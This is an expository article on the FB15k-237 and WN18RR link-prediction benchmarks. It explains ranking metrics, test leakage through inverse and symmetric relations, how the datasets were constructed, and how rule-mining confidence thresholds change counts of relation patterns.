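# Symmetric, inverse and compositional relations in FB15k-237 and WN18RR, and what scores on these benchmarks measure

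## Link prediction, its scores and the three relation patterns

A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a triple (h, r, t), made up of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. For example, (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu) is a triple. If the entities are drawn as points, each triple is an arrow from its head to its tail, labelled with the relation. Search engines and question-answering systems use knowledge graphs, some with billions of triples, but even the largest have gaps. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that over 70% of the people in Freebase, a very large public graph, have no recorded place of birth.

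Link prediction is the task of inferring missing facts in a knowledge graph from the facts already there. Suppose the graph contains Barack Obama's birthplace, Honolulu, and the triple (Honolulu, located in, USA), but not his nationality. A program receives the incomplete triple (Barack Obama, nationality, ?) and ranks every entity in the graph as a possible answer. It does well if it ranks USA at or near the top. Most such programs are embedding models, which represent entities and relations as vectors or matrices and use them to compute a plausibility score for any triple. Others apply explicit if-then rules.

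Researchers mostly compare these programs on small extracts from two sources. One of them, Freebase, was an open database of general knowledge, strong on films, awards and sport. It combined user contributions with material from sites such as Wikipedia. Metaweb launched it in 2007, and Google, which later bought Metaweb, closed it in 2016. *Comprehensive Analysis of Freebase and Dataset Creation for Robust Evaluation* (Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 80 million nodes and 1.9 billion triples in the full download. It also reports that, of 53 papers from 2022 that used common link-prediction datasets, 48 used data from Freebase.

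WordNet is a dictionary of English for computer programs. It sorts nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into sets of synonyms, one set per meaning, and links the sets by a handful of relations (Miller 1995, *WordNet*). The most important relation for nouns is the hypernym, or broader term. For example, maple is the hypernym of sugar maple, and sugar maple is a hyponym of maple. An entity in a WordNet graph is a word sense, so the first and second noun senses of "score" are different entities.

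### Ranks, MRR and Hits@k

To test a model, researchers divide a dataset's triples into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to choose settings, such as the length of the vectors or when to stop training, and they do not use the test set until the end. Each test triple gives two questions, one with the tail missing, (h, r, ?), and one with the head missing, (?, r, t). For each question, the model orders all the entities, and the correct entity's position in that list is its rank.

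A question can have several correct answers, which makes the plain rank unfair. Take the test triple (Barack Obama, parent, Natasha Obama), where the relation runs from parent to child. A model that places Malia Obama above her sister has made no mistake, yet the plain rank counts it as one. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, proposed the remedy in 2013: before reading off the rank, remove every other candidate that would complete a triple found anywhere in the training, validation or test set. With G for those three sets together, the filtered rank of the correct tail t is

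rank(t) = 1 + the number of entities e with score(h, r, e) > score(h, r, t) and (h, r, e) not in G.

The filter removes only answers recorded in the dataset, so a model loses points if it ranks first a true answer that is missing from the dataset.

Two averages over all the questions turn the ranks into a score. The mean reciprocal rank, MRR, is the mean of 1/rank. Hits@k is the share of questions whose correct answer ranks in the top k, usually with k = 1, 3 or 10. Here is a toy test set of two triples, and so four questions, with invented ranks:

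| Question | Correct answer | Plain rank | Other known answers above it | Filtered rank | 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Barack Obama, parent, ?) | Natasha Obama | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (?, parent, Natasha Obama) | Barack Obama | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| (Barack Obama, nationality, ?) | USA | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| (?, nationality, USA) | Barack Obama | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.05 |

The filtered MRR is (1.00 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.45. One of the four answers ranks first, so Hits@1 is 25%. Hits@3 is 50% and Hits@10 is 75%. Without the filter, the same model would have an MRR of 0.275 and a Hits@1 of zero.

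Nothing in the last question singles out Obama from other citizens of the United States, and the 19 entities still above him after filtering may include real citizens whose nationality nobody entered. Such questions are common where many heads share one tail. MRR changes little when a poor rank on one of them gets worse. If Obama fell from 20th place to 200th, MRR would drop only from 0.45 to 0.44, while the mean of the four ranks would rise from 6.75 to 51.75. Rossi and colleagues give the mean rank's sensitivity to outliers as the reason researchers have moved to MRR.

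Ranking also needs a rule for ties. Some published programs place the correct answer first among all entities with the same score, so a model that gave every entity the same score would get a perfect result, as Rossi and colleagues point out. For models whose code used this rule, they instead gave the correct answer the average position of the tied group.

### Rules and patterns

Link prediction is possible because the facts in a graph depend on one another. The step from Obama's birthplace to his nationality follows a rule, which in logical notation reads

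place_of_birth(x, y) ∧ located_in(y, z) ⇒ nationality(x, z).

r(x, y) is another way to write the triple (x, r, y), and ∧ means "and". The part before the arrow is the rule's body, and the part after it is the conclusion. (Many papers, including *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020), call the conclusion the "head", which is unrelated to the head entity of a triple.) With Obama, Honolulu and USA as x, y and z, the body is true in the graph, so the rule predicts the missing triple. The prediction can be wrong, because many people are not citizens of the country where they were born.

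A few rule shapes are common enough to have names. The definitions below follow *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the embedding model of that name.

A relation r is symmetric if, for all x and y, r(x, y) ⇒ r(y, x). WordNet's verb_group, which links "begin" and "start" in both directions, is symmetric, as is marriage in Freebase. A relation is antisymmetric if, for all x and y, r(x, y) ⇒ ¬r(y, x), where ¬ means "not". For example, flower is the hypernym of sunflower and Obama has the nationality USA, but neither relation holds in reverse. An antisymmetry rule implies that a triple is false, so it can eliminate a candidate but can't supply one. Sun and colleagues treat symmetry and antisymmetry as a single type, so the four definitions give three patterns.

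Inversion links two different relations: r1(x, y) ⇒ r2(y, x). In WordNet, (sunflower, hypernym, flower) implies (flower, hyponym, sunflower). Freebase has one relation from directors to their films and another from films to their directors, so the fact that James Ivory directed *A Room with a View* appears once in each direction. Counts of reverse relations depend on whether symmetric relations are included. Akrami and colleagues include them, treating a symmetric relation as its own reverse, and so count 17 of the 18 relations in the WordNet extract WN18 as reverse relations. When one triple of a reversed pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model can answer by looking up the reversed triple, a flaw that researchers call test leakage.

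Composition joins two steps into one: r1(x, y) ∧ r2(y, z) ⇒ r3(x, z). The three relations may be the same. For example, maple is the hypernym of sugar maple and tree is the hypernym of maple, so tree is also a broader term for sugar maple. The inference is sound, but Miller notes that a noun in WordNet usually has only one hypernym, its immediate one, so the graph will seldom contain the conclusion. Sun and colleagues give a Freebase example about film awards. If a person won an award in some category and was nominated for some film, then the film was nominated in that category. This rule has exceptions, because a person who won for directing may have been nominated for the film as a writer.

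Papers differ on what counts as a composition. The strict definition has two steps, both pointing forwards. Akrami and colleagues illustrate rules with the example that if a is a citizen of c and a has a child b, then b is a citizen of c. The chain from b to c first goes from child to parent, against the direction of has_child, so the rule fits the formula only if relations may be read backwards. Rossi and colleagues allow this when they collect paths between entities, and they accept paths of up to three steps.

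The definition also requires a rule to hold for all x and y. Almost no rule would meet that condition in a real graph, because exceptions and missing facts are common. Anyone who counts patterns therefore has to accept rules that hold often enough, and must choose a minimum confidence. A rule's confidence is the share of cases with a true body in which the graph also contains the conclusion.

### The four datasets

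Bordes and colleagues introduced FB15k, drawn from Freebase, and WN18, drawn from WordNet. Inverse relations caused test leakage in both, so other researchers removed them to create successor datasets. Toutanova and Chen derived FB15k-237 from FB15k in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, and Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017) derived WN18RR from WN18 in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*.

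| | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 14,951 | 14,541 | 40,943 | 40,943 |
| Relations | 1,345 | 237 | 18 | 11 |
| Training triples | 483,142 | 272,115 | 141,442 | 86,835 |
| Validation triples | 50,000 | 17,535 | 5,000 | 3,034 |
| Test triples | 59,071 | 20,466 | 5,000 | 3,134 |

Two published test set sizes are misprints. Rossi and colleagues give 50,971 for FB15k, and Akrami and colleagues give 20,046 for FB15k-237. The first cannot be right, because the table's three figures for FB15k add up to 592,213 triples, the total that Bordes and colleagues give.

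FB15k-237 has about 19 training triples for each entity and WN18RR about two, so a model has far less training data about a typical word sense than about a typical film or actor. WN18RR also has a smaller test set, with 6,268 questions to FB15k-237's 40,932. Chance has almost no effect on scores for either benchmark. A random ordering of the entities in FB15k-237 would put the correct one in the top ten about 0.07% of the time. The RotatE model did so 53.3% of the time, with an MRR of 0.338. On WN18RR, it did so 57.1% of the time, with an MRR of 0.476.

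### How each dataset acquired its "key" patterns

Researchers came to describe these datasets by their patterns through work on the models. Bordes and colleagues had already argued in 2013 that a model for large, general graphs should first capture the most frequent patterns of connection. Later researchers worked out mathematically which patterns a given model could represent. Some models, for example, score (x, r, y) and (y, r, x) identically and so treat every relation as symmetric. Given these limits, listing the patterns in each dataset seemed likely to explain why a model did well on one benchmark and badly on another. Sun and colleagues tabulated the patterns each model could express, named the patterns that were "key" to each dataset, and used both to interpret their results.

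For FB15k, they named symmetry or antisymmetry, together with inversion, and cited Toutanova and Chen's finding that for almost 81% of the test triples, another triple directly links the same two entities. They described WN18 the same way. For FB15k-237 and WN18RR, they argued that symmetry or antisymmetry, and composition, remained to be modeled because the inverse relations had been removed. They gave no count of compositions with this argument.

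The description is not very consistent even within the paper. When discussing the scores, the authors call composition the main pattern of FB15k-237 and symmetry one of the main patterns of WN18RR, because almost every word there has a symmetric relation. Elsewhere they take their composition example from FB15k-237 because WN18 has "no significant composition pattern". But WN18RR is a subset of WN18, so it is hard to see how composition could be too rare to study in WN18 and yet be a main pattern of WN18RR. Deleting triples cannot create new instances of composition. It can only make the surviving instances a larger share of the triples, and since WN18RR keeps 93,003 of WN18's 151,442 triples, that share can grow by a factor of at most about 1.6.

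Later papers still repeated the description. *HousE* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same words for both FB15k-237 and WN18RR, and *Joint embedding in Hierarchical distance and semantic representation learning for link prediction* (2023) also lists composition among the main patterns of WN18RR. *Link Prediction with Attention Applied on Multiple Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (2023) instead describes WN18RR as a mixture of symmetric, antisymmetric and hierarchical relations and attributes composition only to FB15k-237. Papers that counted the patterns are more useful here. *LineaRE* (2020) reports what share of the test triples each pattern could account for, and names composition as the key to FB15k-237 and symmetry as the key to WN18RR. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020) searched both datasets for patterns and detected no inverse relations in either.

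Even if the list of patterns is correct, the scores can be interpreted in more than one way. *On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2018) argues that the ranking test suits question answering better than graph completion, because every test question makes sense and has an answer. No test question asks who or what was born in Einstein, so a model is not penalized for finding (Ulm, bornIn, Einstein) plausible. A model can also answer correctly without using a pattern. One that has captured the connection between birthplace, location and nationality will rank USA first for Obama, but so will one that ranks the most common nationality first for everybody, and both get the same score for that answer. It is therefore unclear how much a score on FB15k-237 or WN18RR reflects a model's ability to infer.

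## How the datasets were built and why their patterns differ

FB15k and WN18, the predecessors of FB15k-237 and WN18RR, hold most of their triples in both directions, as their sources did. Freebase stored each new fact as two reversed triples and used a special relation, reverse_property, to record which relations are inverses of each other, such as film/directed_by and director/film. Of the 18 relations in WN18, Akrami and colleagues count 14 as seven inverse pairs and three more as symmetric. The pair has_part and part_of, for example, yields both (Europe, has_part, Estonia) and (Estonia, part_of, Europe).

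Bordes and colleagues chose the entities and relations of FB15k by frequency, requiring at least 100 occurrences of each, and then split the triples at random. As a result, many test triples have their mirror image in the training set. Mirrored triples would do little harm if both always went into the same set.

### Counting the leaked triples

Papers put the leakage in FB15k at either 81% or 70% of the test triples because their definitions of leakage differ. In a July 2015 workshop paper, Toutanova and Chen counted every test triple whose two entities also occur together in a training triple, in either direction and with any relation. This gave 80.9% for FB15k and 94.0% for WN18. For example, a test triple about the city where someone died counts if a training triple gives the same city as the person's birthplace, although one doesn't imply the other.

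Akrami and colleagues counted only the test triples whose exact reverse is in the training set. They took the list of reversed relations from a Freebase snapshot of 5 May 2013, which contains 99.54% of FB15k's triples. In FB15k, 41,529 of the 59,071 test triples (70.3%) had a reverse in the training set. In WN18, 4,658 of the 5,000 test triples (93.2%) did.

Later papers have often cited the share of test triples whose entities are directly linked in training as if it were the smaller share that have an inverse there. Dettmers and colleagues describe the larger figures, 94% for WN18 and 81% for FB15k, as leakage through inverse relations. Akrami, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, also wrote that 81% of FB15k's test triples have their inverse in the training set, two years before some of the same researchers published the lower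 count. The confusion hardly matters for WN18, where the two counts differ by about 42 triples, but in FB15k they differ by about 6,300. Near-duplicate relations explain part of that gap, since 2,701 test triples have a near-duplicate in training and 1,847 have a reversed near-duplicate. Even if none of these also had an exact reverse, about 1,700 test triples would remain whose entities share only a looser connection. The figure to cite for inversion in FB15k is therefore 70%, because 81% counts direct links of any kind.

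In WN18, 93.2% of test triples have their reverse in the training set, which is about as high as a random split allows. The training set holds 93.4% of the dataset's triples, so even if every triple had a reverse, only about 93.4% of test triples would have theirs in training. Nearly every fact in WN18 must therefore appear in both directions.

Akrami and colleagues object that such test triples are easy and unrealistic. Both triples of a pair enter the graph together, so in practice nobody would have one and need to predict the other.

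### The inverse model

Toutanova and Chen had already shown that a simple linear model could score well using mainly the relations that directly link a pair of entities in the training set. Its MRR was 0.779 on FB15k, compared with 0.555 for their best single embedding model, and 0.938 on WN18.

Dettmers and colleagues isolated inversion with something simpler still, a rule-based program that they call the inverse model. It works in three steps:

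1. For each two relations r1 and r2, compute the share of training triples (x, r1, y) for which (y, r2, x) is also in the training set.
2. Treat r1 and r2 as inverses if that share is at least 0.99 − (f_v + f_t), where f_v and f_t are the fractions of the whole dataset in the validation and test sets. The subtraction allows for reversed triples that the random split moved out of training. The threshold comes to about 0.81 for FB15k and 0.92 for WN18.
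3. For each test triple, look for reversed triples outside the test set. If there are k matches, assign them the top k ranks in random order. If there are none, give the correct answer a random rank.

To answer a question about (feline, hyponym, cat), for instance, the program needs only the training triple (cat, hypernym, feline) and the knowledge that the two relations are inverses. A symmetric relation can pass the test as its own inverse. The program knows nothing else about the graph, yet on the older datasets it kept up with ConvE, the neural network that Dettmers and colleagues introduced in the same paper:

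| Dataset | Inverse model, MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@10 | ConvE, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18 | 0.963 | 95.3% | 96.4% | 0.943 |
| FB15k | 0.660 | 65.8% | 66.0% | 0.657 |
| WN18RR | 0.35 | 35% | 35% | 0.43 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.010 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.325 |

The inverse model ranks the correct answer at or near the top if there is a match, and almost anywhere if there isn't. Its three scores are therefore nearly equal within most rows, and its MRR is close to the share of test triples with a match. ConvE's errors are less extreme. On FB15k its MRR is no better than the inverse model's, but it ranks 83.1% of the correct answers in the top ten.

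The scores differ slightly from the leakage counts. On WN18, the inverse model's Hits@1 is higher than the share of test triples with a direct link in training, probably because the model may also look up matches in the validation set. On FB15k, its Hits@1 is below 70.3%, possibly because the threshold missed some pairs of relations. A similar program by Akrami and colleagues, which accepts relations whose entity pairs overlap by more than 80%, had a Hits@1 of 71.6% on FB15k. They also quote 68.9% for the original inverse model, while the table has 65.8%. Dettmers and colleagues mention that the FB15k results became slightly worse after they corrected an error in their script, which may explain the difference.

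### FB15k-237

Toutanova and Chen built a dataset called FB15KSelected from FB15k. They wanted to assume that the trivial consequences of symmetry and inversion were already filled in, leaving only facts that take more inference.

To build FB15k-237, Toutanova and Chen first kept only the 401 most frequent relations in FB15k. They then compared the sets of entity pairs that the relations connect. They treated two relations as near-duplicates if at least 97% of the pairs were common to both, and as inverses if the same overlap appeared after swapping head and tail in one of them. For example, award/award_nominee was identified as the inverse of award_nominee/award. They kept one relation from each group of near-duplicates or inverses, which left 237.

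Finally, Toutanova and Chen removed every validation and test triple whose two entities were already linked in a training triple, and they report that no such triples remain in the test set. They note that these links "could admittedly be legitimately present in a realistic scenario", but they removed them to catch trivial cases that the comparison of relations had missed.

The paper gives no separate count of the triples this direct-link filter removed, but the sizes of the sets allow an estimate. Selecting relations should shrink the three sets of a randomly divided dataset by about the same proportion, yet the training set kept 56% of its triples and the test set only 35%. At 56%, the test set would have had about 33,300 triples instead of 20,466, so the filter must have removed roughly 12,800, or nearly four in ten. All of these belonged to relations kept after the 97% test.

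Some of them were surely informative. Akrami and colleagues point out that place of birth and place of death may share many entity pairs without being redundant, and that such a filter discards useful test triples along with trivial ones. Toutanova and Chen also missed some inverses because they did not use Freebase's own reverse_property records. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues found that FB15k-237 still contains both the relation from an educational institution to its campuses and the relation from a campus back to its institution, which Freebase lists as reverses. FB15k-237 is therefore not entirely free of inverse relations, but this pair can't leak answers from the training set to the test set, because the direct-link filter removes any test triple whose reverse is in training.

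The filter also explains the inverse model's near-zero score. Since no test triple has its reverse in the training set, any matches must come from the validation set.

### WN18RR

The making of WN18RR was simpler. Dettmers and colleagues kept one relation from each of the seven mirrored pairs in WN18, which reduced 18 relations to 11. They write that they derived it by "the same procedure" as FB15k-237, but that can only refer to the removal of relations. Li, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Knowledge Graph Embedding Extrapolate to Unseen Data*, state plainly that FB15k-237 bars direct connections for validation and test triples and that WN18RR has no such restriction. The sizes agree with them:

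| Share of the parent dataset's triples kept | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, from FB15k | 56% | 35% | 35% |
| WN18RR, from WN18 | 61% | 61% | 63% |

Removing one relation from each inverse pair does not remove symmetric relations, which are their own reverse. *Predicting Semantic Relations using Global Graph Properties* (2018) lists four that remain in WN18RR: also_see, derivationally_related_form, similar_to and verb_group. Akrami and colleagues count three, leaving out also_see. Among these three, they found 1,052 test triples whose reverse is in the training set, or 33.57% of the test set. That share is close to the inverse model's score of 0.35, which Dettmers and colleagues attribute to symmetric relations.

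### One symmetric fact under both procedures

WordNet's verb_group relation is symmetric. If the random split puts (begin, verb_group, start) in the training set and (start, verb_group, begin) in the test set, the WN18RR procedure leaves both in place, because verb_group has no separate inverse relation to delete. A model can then answer (start, verb_group, ?) by reversing the training triple. The FB15k-237 procedure would delete the test triple, because a training triple already links "begin" and "start".

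Learning symmetry therefore helps a model a great deal on WN18RR, but no FB15k-237 test triple can be predicted by reversing a training triple, however many symmetric relations the dataset contains. A model can still learn from the training set that these relations are symmetric, but the test set no longer includes the questions that this knowledge would directly answer.

Learning that a relation is symmetric can even lower a model's score. Filtered ranking ignores other correct answers only if their triples are in the dataset, so it can't account for the triples that Toutanova and Chen dropped. For example, the training set might contain (Spain, borders, France) while the reverse triple was dropped. If the test query is (France, borders, ?) and the expected answer is Italy, a model that has learned the symmetry may rank Spain above Italy. This counts as an error, even though Spain is also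 correct.

It is unclear how much this matters on FB15k-237. In *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li (2025) measured the effect of missing answers on much larger graphs. They trained models on a random tenth of a Freebase dataset and computed the ranks twice, first removing the known answers found in that tenth and then removing those found in the full dataset. Using the full dataset raised MRR by 3.94% to 6.98%, depending on the model and the dataset. The filter removed far fewer triples from FB15k-237, so the average effect is probably smaller, but it would fall mainly on models that reverse symmetric facts correctly.

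### Why WordNet supplies symmetry and Freebase seldom does

The two benchmarks differ because of their sources as well as the filter. WN18RR has only 11 relations, so a single large one can dominate it. More than 34% of its training triples belong to derivationally_related_form, which links words of different parts of speech that share a root. Akrami and colleagues give "question" and "inquire" as an example from the dataset. The relation is symmetric, and WordNet records both directions. The three relations that Akrami and colleagues call symmetric make up 30,933 of the 86,835 training triples.

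Entity types limit which Freebase relations can be symmetric. Every entity has one or more types, such as person, film or award, and a relation's name almost determines the types at its two ends. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues checked 2,891 relations in a cleaned version of the full database. For 2,510 of them, a single type covered the heads of at least 99% of the triples, and for 2,559 a single type covered the tails of at least 99%. The relation comedian/genres, for example, links comedians to genres of comedy, so it can't be symmetric, because a comedian isn't a genre. Only relations with compatible types at both ends, such as marriage between two people, can be symmetric.

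A relation can be symmetric only if the entities it links have compatible types. A Freebase relation between directors and films therefore can't be symmetric, while any WordNet relation between words of the same kind could be. Compatible types don't guarantee symmetry, however. WordNet's hypernym relation links one noun sense to another but runs in only one direction.

### Joined relations

Many facts involve more than two entities, and the way Freebase represents them also leads to overlap between relations. An award nomination, for instance, has a nominee, an award and usually a work. Freebase represents the nomination as its own node, called a mediator node or compound value type (CVT), with an edge to each participant. FB15k and FB15k-237 omit these nodes and join two edges that meet at one into a single relation, so an award and a nominated film, which are two steps apart in Freebase,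 become direct neighbours.

Joined relations have long double names, such as `award_category/nominees . award_nomination/nominated_for`, and make up most of the relations in both FB15k and FB15k-237. In FB15k, Akrami and colleagues count 707 joined relations out of 1,345, and these account for 396,148 of the 592,213 triples. In *FB15k-CVT*, Iferroudjene, Charpenay and Zimmermann count 144 joined relations and 93 direct ones in FB15k-237.

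Joining the participants of a mediator node directly can increase the number of edges. A mediator node with n participants has n edges, but the participants form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four participants can give six relations. Rossi and colleagues note that this makes parts of the graph much denser, that the new edges are often redundant, and that many of them were removed when FB15k-237 was built.

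To find the redundancy in FB15k, Akrami and colleagues used an overlap test much like Toutanova and Chen's. Let T1 and T2 be the sets of (head, tail) pairs that the relations r1 and r2 connect. The relations are near-duplicates if

|T1 ∩ T2| / |T1| > 0.8 and |T1 ∩ T2| / |T2| > 0.8,

where |T| is the number of pairs in T, and ∩ selects the pairs that two sets share. For reverse duplicates, they swap head and tail in every pair of T2 first. Both conditions are necessary. If r1 had ten pairs and r2 had a thousand that included those ten, the first ratio would be 1 but the second only 0.01, and the relations would not be duplicates.

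In one of their examples, from football, a direct Freebase relation links a position to the players who play there over their careers. A joined relation also links positions to players, but through a mediator node for a player's place in a team's roster. Most footballers keep the same position throughout their careers, so the pairs the two relations share make up 87% of the direct relation's pairs and 97% of the joined relation's. The two would count as duplicates at a threshold of 0.8, but not if both shares had to reach 97%. Toutanova and Chen needed their direct-link filter for this kind of overlap.

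Nearly all of these cases result from joining. Akrami and colleagues found 84 pairs of duplicate relations in FB15k, and 80 of them include at least one joined relation, as do 63 of the 67 pairs of reverse duplicates. WordNet has no equivalent of joined relations. By the counts given earlier, direct links other than exact reverses account for less than 1% of the test triples in WN18, compared with more than 10% in FB15k.

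Joined relations also produce composition. Suppose a mediator node connects an award, a person and a film, and the dataset joins all three pairs. The graph then contains direct relations from the award to the person, from the person to the film, and from the award to the film. The first two form the body of a composition rule and the third is its conclusion. The rule holds here because all three edges came from one nomination. Sun and colleagues' example of composition, about awards and nominated films, has this structure.

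The same step creates exceptions to the rule. If a person has two nominations, award A for film F and award B for film G, the joined graph links the person to both awards and both films but no longer records which award goes with which film. The rule then wrongly predicts that film G was nominated for award A. The dataset also lacks some links that the rule predicts correctly. Iferroudjene and colleagues give the example of Fran Walsh, whose song for *The Return of the King* was nominated for an Academy Award. FB15k links her to the film and to the award but does not link the film to the award. The researchers could not tell what criteria the dataset's makers used to keep some pairs and drop others.

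There is some evidence that joining relations produces more rules on a larger scale. *Rule2Text* (2025) ran a rule-mining program on FB15k-237 and on two versions of the full Freebase, one with mediator nodes and one with joined relations. The program found more rules in each of the two datasets with joined relations than in the version with mediator nodes. The count includes all kinds of rules, so it doesn't show how many of the extra ones are compositions.

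Joined relations may also make prediction easier, but this is less certain. In Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues' experiments on full-scale Freebase, RotatE's MRR fell from 0.80 with joined relations to 0.73 with mediator nodes, and the other models' scores, except TransR's, fell by similar or larger amounts.

The joined relations were easy to predict. RotatE had an MRR of 0.92 on them and 0.76 on ordinary relations. Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li conclude that joining leads researchers to overestimate their models. But relations that end at a mediator node were also easy. RotatE scored 0.88 on them, and TransE did better on them than on joined relations (0.96 against 0.90). Part of the advantage may therefore come from the kind of facts that Freebase stores using mediator nodes, a possibility that the 2023 paper also raises.

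The direct-link filter in FB15k-237 does not affect the triangles. It removes a test triple if a training triple links the same two entities, but not if they are connected only through a third entity. If a test triple links an award to a film, for example, the training set may still link the award to a nominee and the nominee to the film. The filter therefore prevents models from answering test triples by looking up a symmetric or inverse training triple, but they can still find answers by composing relations.

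## Mining patterns and choosing a confidence threshold

Joined relations in FB15k-237 create composition rules that have exceptions, so the amount of composition in the dataset depends on how many exceptions a rule is allowed. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* reports 147 composite relations in FB15k-237, while *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports 5,873 composition patterns. For WN18RR, the figures are 1 and 35. Both papers can be correct because they count different units and require different amounts of evidence.

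### Counting the cases behind a rule

Most counts of patterns follow the same steps:

1. List the candidate rules. A dataset with R relations has R candidates for symmetry, R(R − 1) for inversion and R³ for composition.
2. For each candidate, count the body instances, which are the cases where its body is true in the graph. Then count the pattern instances, which are the body instances whose conclusion is also in the graph.
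3. Divide the pattern instances by the body instances to get the rule's confidence.
4. Keep the rules that reach a minimum confidence and a minimum support, where support is the number of pattern instances.

FB15k-237 has 237 relations and about 13.3 million candidate compositions, while WN18RR has 11 relations and 1,331 candidates. A raw count of composition rules will therefore nearly always be higher for FB15k-237, and with so many candidates, some will have a few pattern instances by chance.

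The definition of "support" can differ between papers, which matters when comparing them. In *Bringing Light Into the Dark*, it means the number of body instances, so a rule can have high support and still rarely be correct.

The second step also hides a choice. Take the rule that actors have the nationality of the country their films come from:

actor_film(x, y) ∧ film_country(y, z) ⇒ nationality(x, z).

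Suppose an American actor appears in ten American films and a French actor appears in one. If every combination of actor, film and country counts, the rule has 11 body instances and 10 pattern instances, so its confidence is 0.91. But the rule makes only two distinct predictions, that each actor is American, and the one about the French actor is wrong, so its confidence is 0.5 if we count distinct pairs of x and z.

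*Bringing Light Into the Dark* and Kim and Kim count every combination. Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues count distinct pairs in *AMIE*, the 2013 paper that introduced the rule-mining program of the same name. They point out that the number of combinations can rise when a rule gets longer. With the added condition that x has a friend w, each combination is counted once for every friend of x, although the rule predicts nothing new. Adding a condition can never raise the number of distinct correct pairs, and AMIE's search relies on this.

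### How AMIE and AnyBURL search for rules

AMIE starts from a conclusion, such as nationality(x, z), and adds statements to the body one at a time. Each added statement can introduce one new variable, name a specific entity, or use two variables already in the rule. A symmetry or inversion rule takes one step, while the rule about birthplaces takes two. AMIE first adds place_of_birth(x, y), which introduces y, and then located_in(y, z), which connects y to z. It outputs a rule only when every variable occurs at least twice, so it would not output the unfinished version with place_of_birth alone.

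Trying every extension would take far too long, so AMIE drops any rule that correctly predicts less than 1% of the triples of the relation in its conclusion, a share that Galárraga and colleagues call head coverage. Extending a rule can't increase the number of triples it correctly predicts, so no extension of a dropped rule could reach 1% either. AMIE also leaves out a longer rule if its confidence is no higher than that of the shorter rule it extends. With these cuts, it searched YAGO2, a graph of 948,000 facts, in under four minutes.

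The 1% limit on head coverage requires more correct pairs for larger relations. In the WN18RR training set, derivationally_related_form has 29,715 triples, so a rule that predicts it needs at least 298 correct pairs, while a rule that predicts similar_to, which has 80 triples, needs only one. The limit therefore removes marginal rules about large relations but lets through accidental rules about small ones.

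AnyBURL works in the other direction, from examples to rules. It takes random walks through the graph and turns them into rules by replacing entities with variables (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026, *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*). It might start from the triple (Barack Obama, nationality, USA) and walk from Obama to Honolulu and then to the USA. Because the walk ends at the other entity of the triple, replacing the three entities with x, y and z produces the birthplace rule. Most walks end somewhere else, and AnyBURL turns these into rules that keep a named entity, for example that anyone born in Honolulu is a citizen of the USA.

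AnyBURL runs for a time set by its user, and it estimates each rule's confidence from a sample of body instances. It can therefore miss rules, and two runs may find different ones. This matters little for link prediction, because the walks tend to find the useful rules early, but AnyBURL is less suitable for a complete count. For bodies of one or two statements, a program can check every combination that occurs in the graph.

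AnyBURL also requires different variables to stand for different entities, a condition called object identity, which can greatly change a rule's confidence. Suppose a symmetric relation r links each of three words to the other two, which takes six triples, and consider the composition rule r(x, y) ∧ r(y, z) ⇒ r(x, z). Of the 12 two-step walks, six end at a different word from the one they started at, and the conclusion is true for each. The other six return to the starting word, which gives the false prediction that a word is related to itself. The rule's confidence is 0.5 if those six walks count and 1 if object identity excludes them.

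### Confidence when facts are missing

Standard confidence treats every missing conclusion as an error, even if the fact is true and nobody entered it. Galárraga and colleagues proposed an alternative that rests on a partial completeness assumption: if the graph contains at least one tail for a given head and relation, it contains all of them. On this assumption, a prediction about someone's nationality is wrong if the graph gives that person only other nationalities. If it gives none, the prediction counts neither for nor against the rule. For a rule that concludes r(x, z), the two measures are

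standard confidence = correct pairs / all predicted pairs

PCA confidence = correct pairs / predicted pairs (x, z) whose x has some r-triple in the graph.

Suppose the graph records ten people's birthplaces and the country each birthplace is in. Six of these people have the nationality that the birthplace rule predicts, one has only a different nationality, and three have none recorded. The standard confidence is 6/10, or 0.6. The PCA confidence is 6/7, or about 0.86, because it excludes the three people with no recorded nationality. PCA confidence can never be lower than standard confidence, because it has the same numerator and an equal or smaller denominator.

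The partial completeness assumption is safest for relations with one tail per head, such as date of birth. It's less safe for a word with several related forms, and building a benchmark violates it when a random split moves one of those forms to the test set and leaves the others in training. The word still has some training triples of that relation, so PCA confidence counts the missing one as an error. If the word had only one related form, PCA confidence ignores the case.

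Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Galárraga and colleagues wanted rules that predict new facts, and they say standard confidence mainly describes the known data. That makes it a reasonable starting point for someone who wants to know what a benchmark contains, provided they remember why some triples are absent.

### Relations, rules and single instances

*Bringing Light Into the Dark* uses standard confidence with a threshold of 97% and counts composite relations. A relation is composite if at least one pair of relations composes to it with enough confidence, so thirty good rules for predicting nationality would add only one to the count. The count cannot exceed the number of relations, which is 237 in FB15k-237 and 11 in WN18RR.

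| Relations found at 97% confidence | FB15k-237 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 3 | 3 |
| Antisymmetric | 205 | 7 |
| Inverse | 0 | 0 |
| Composite | 147 | 1 |

The absence of inverse relations is not surprising, since the paper took its 97% threshold from Toutanova and Chen's own procedure for removing them.

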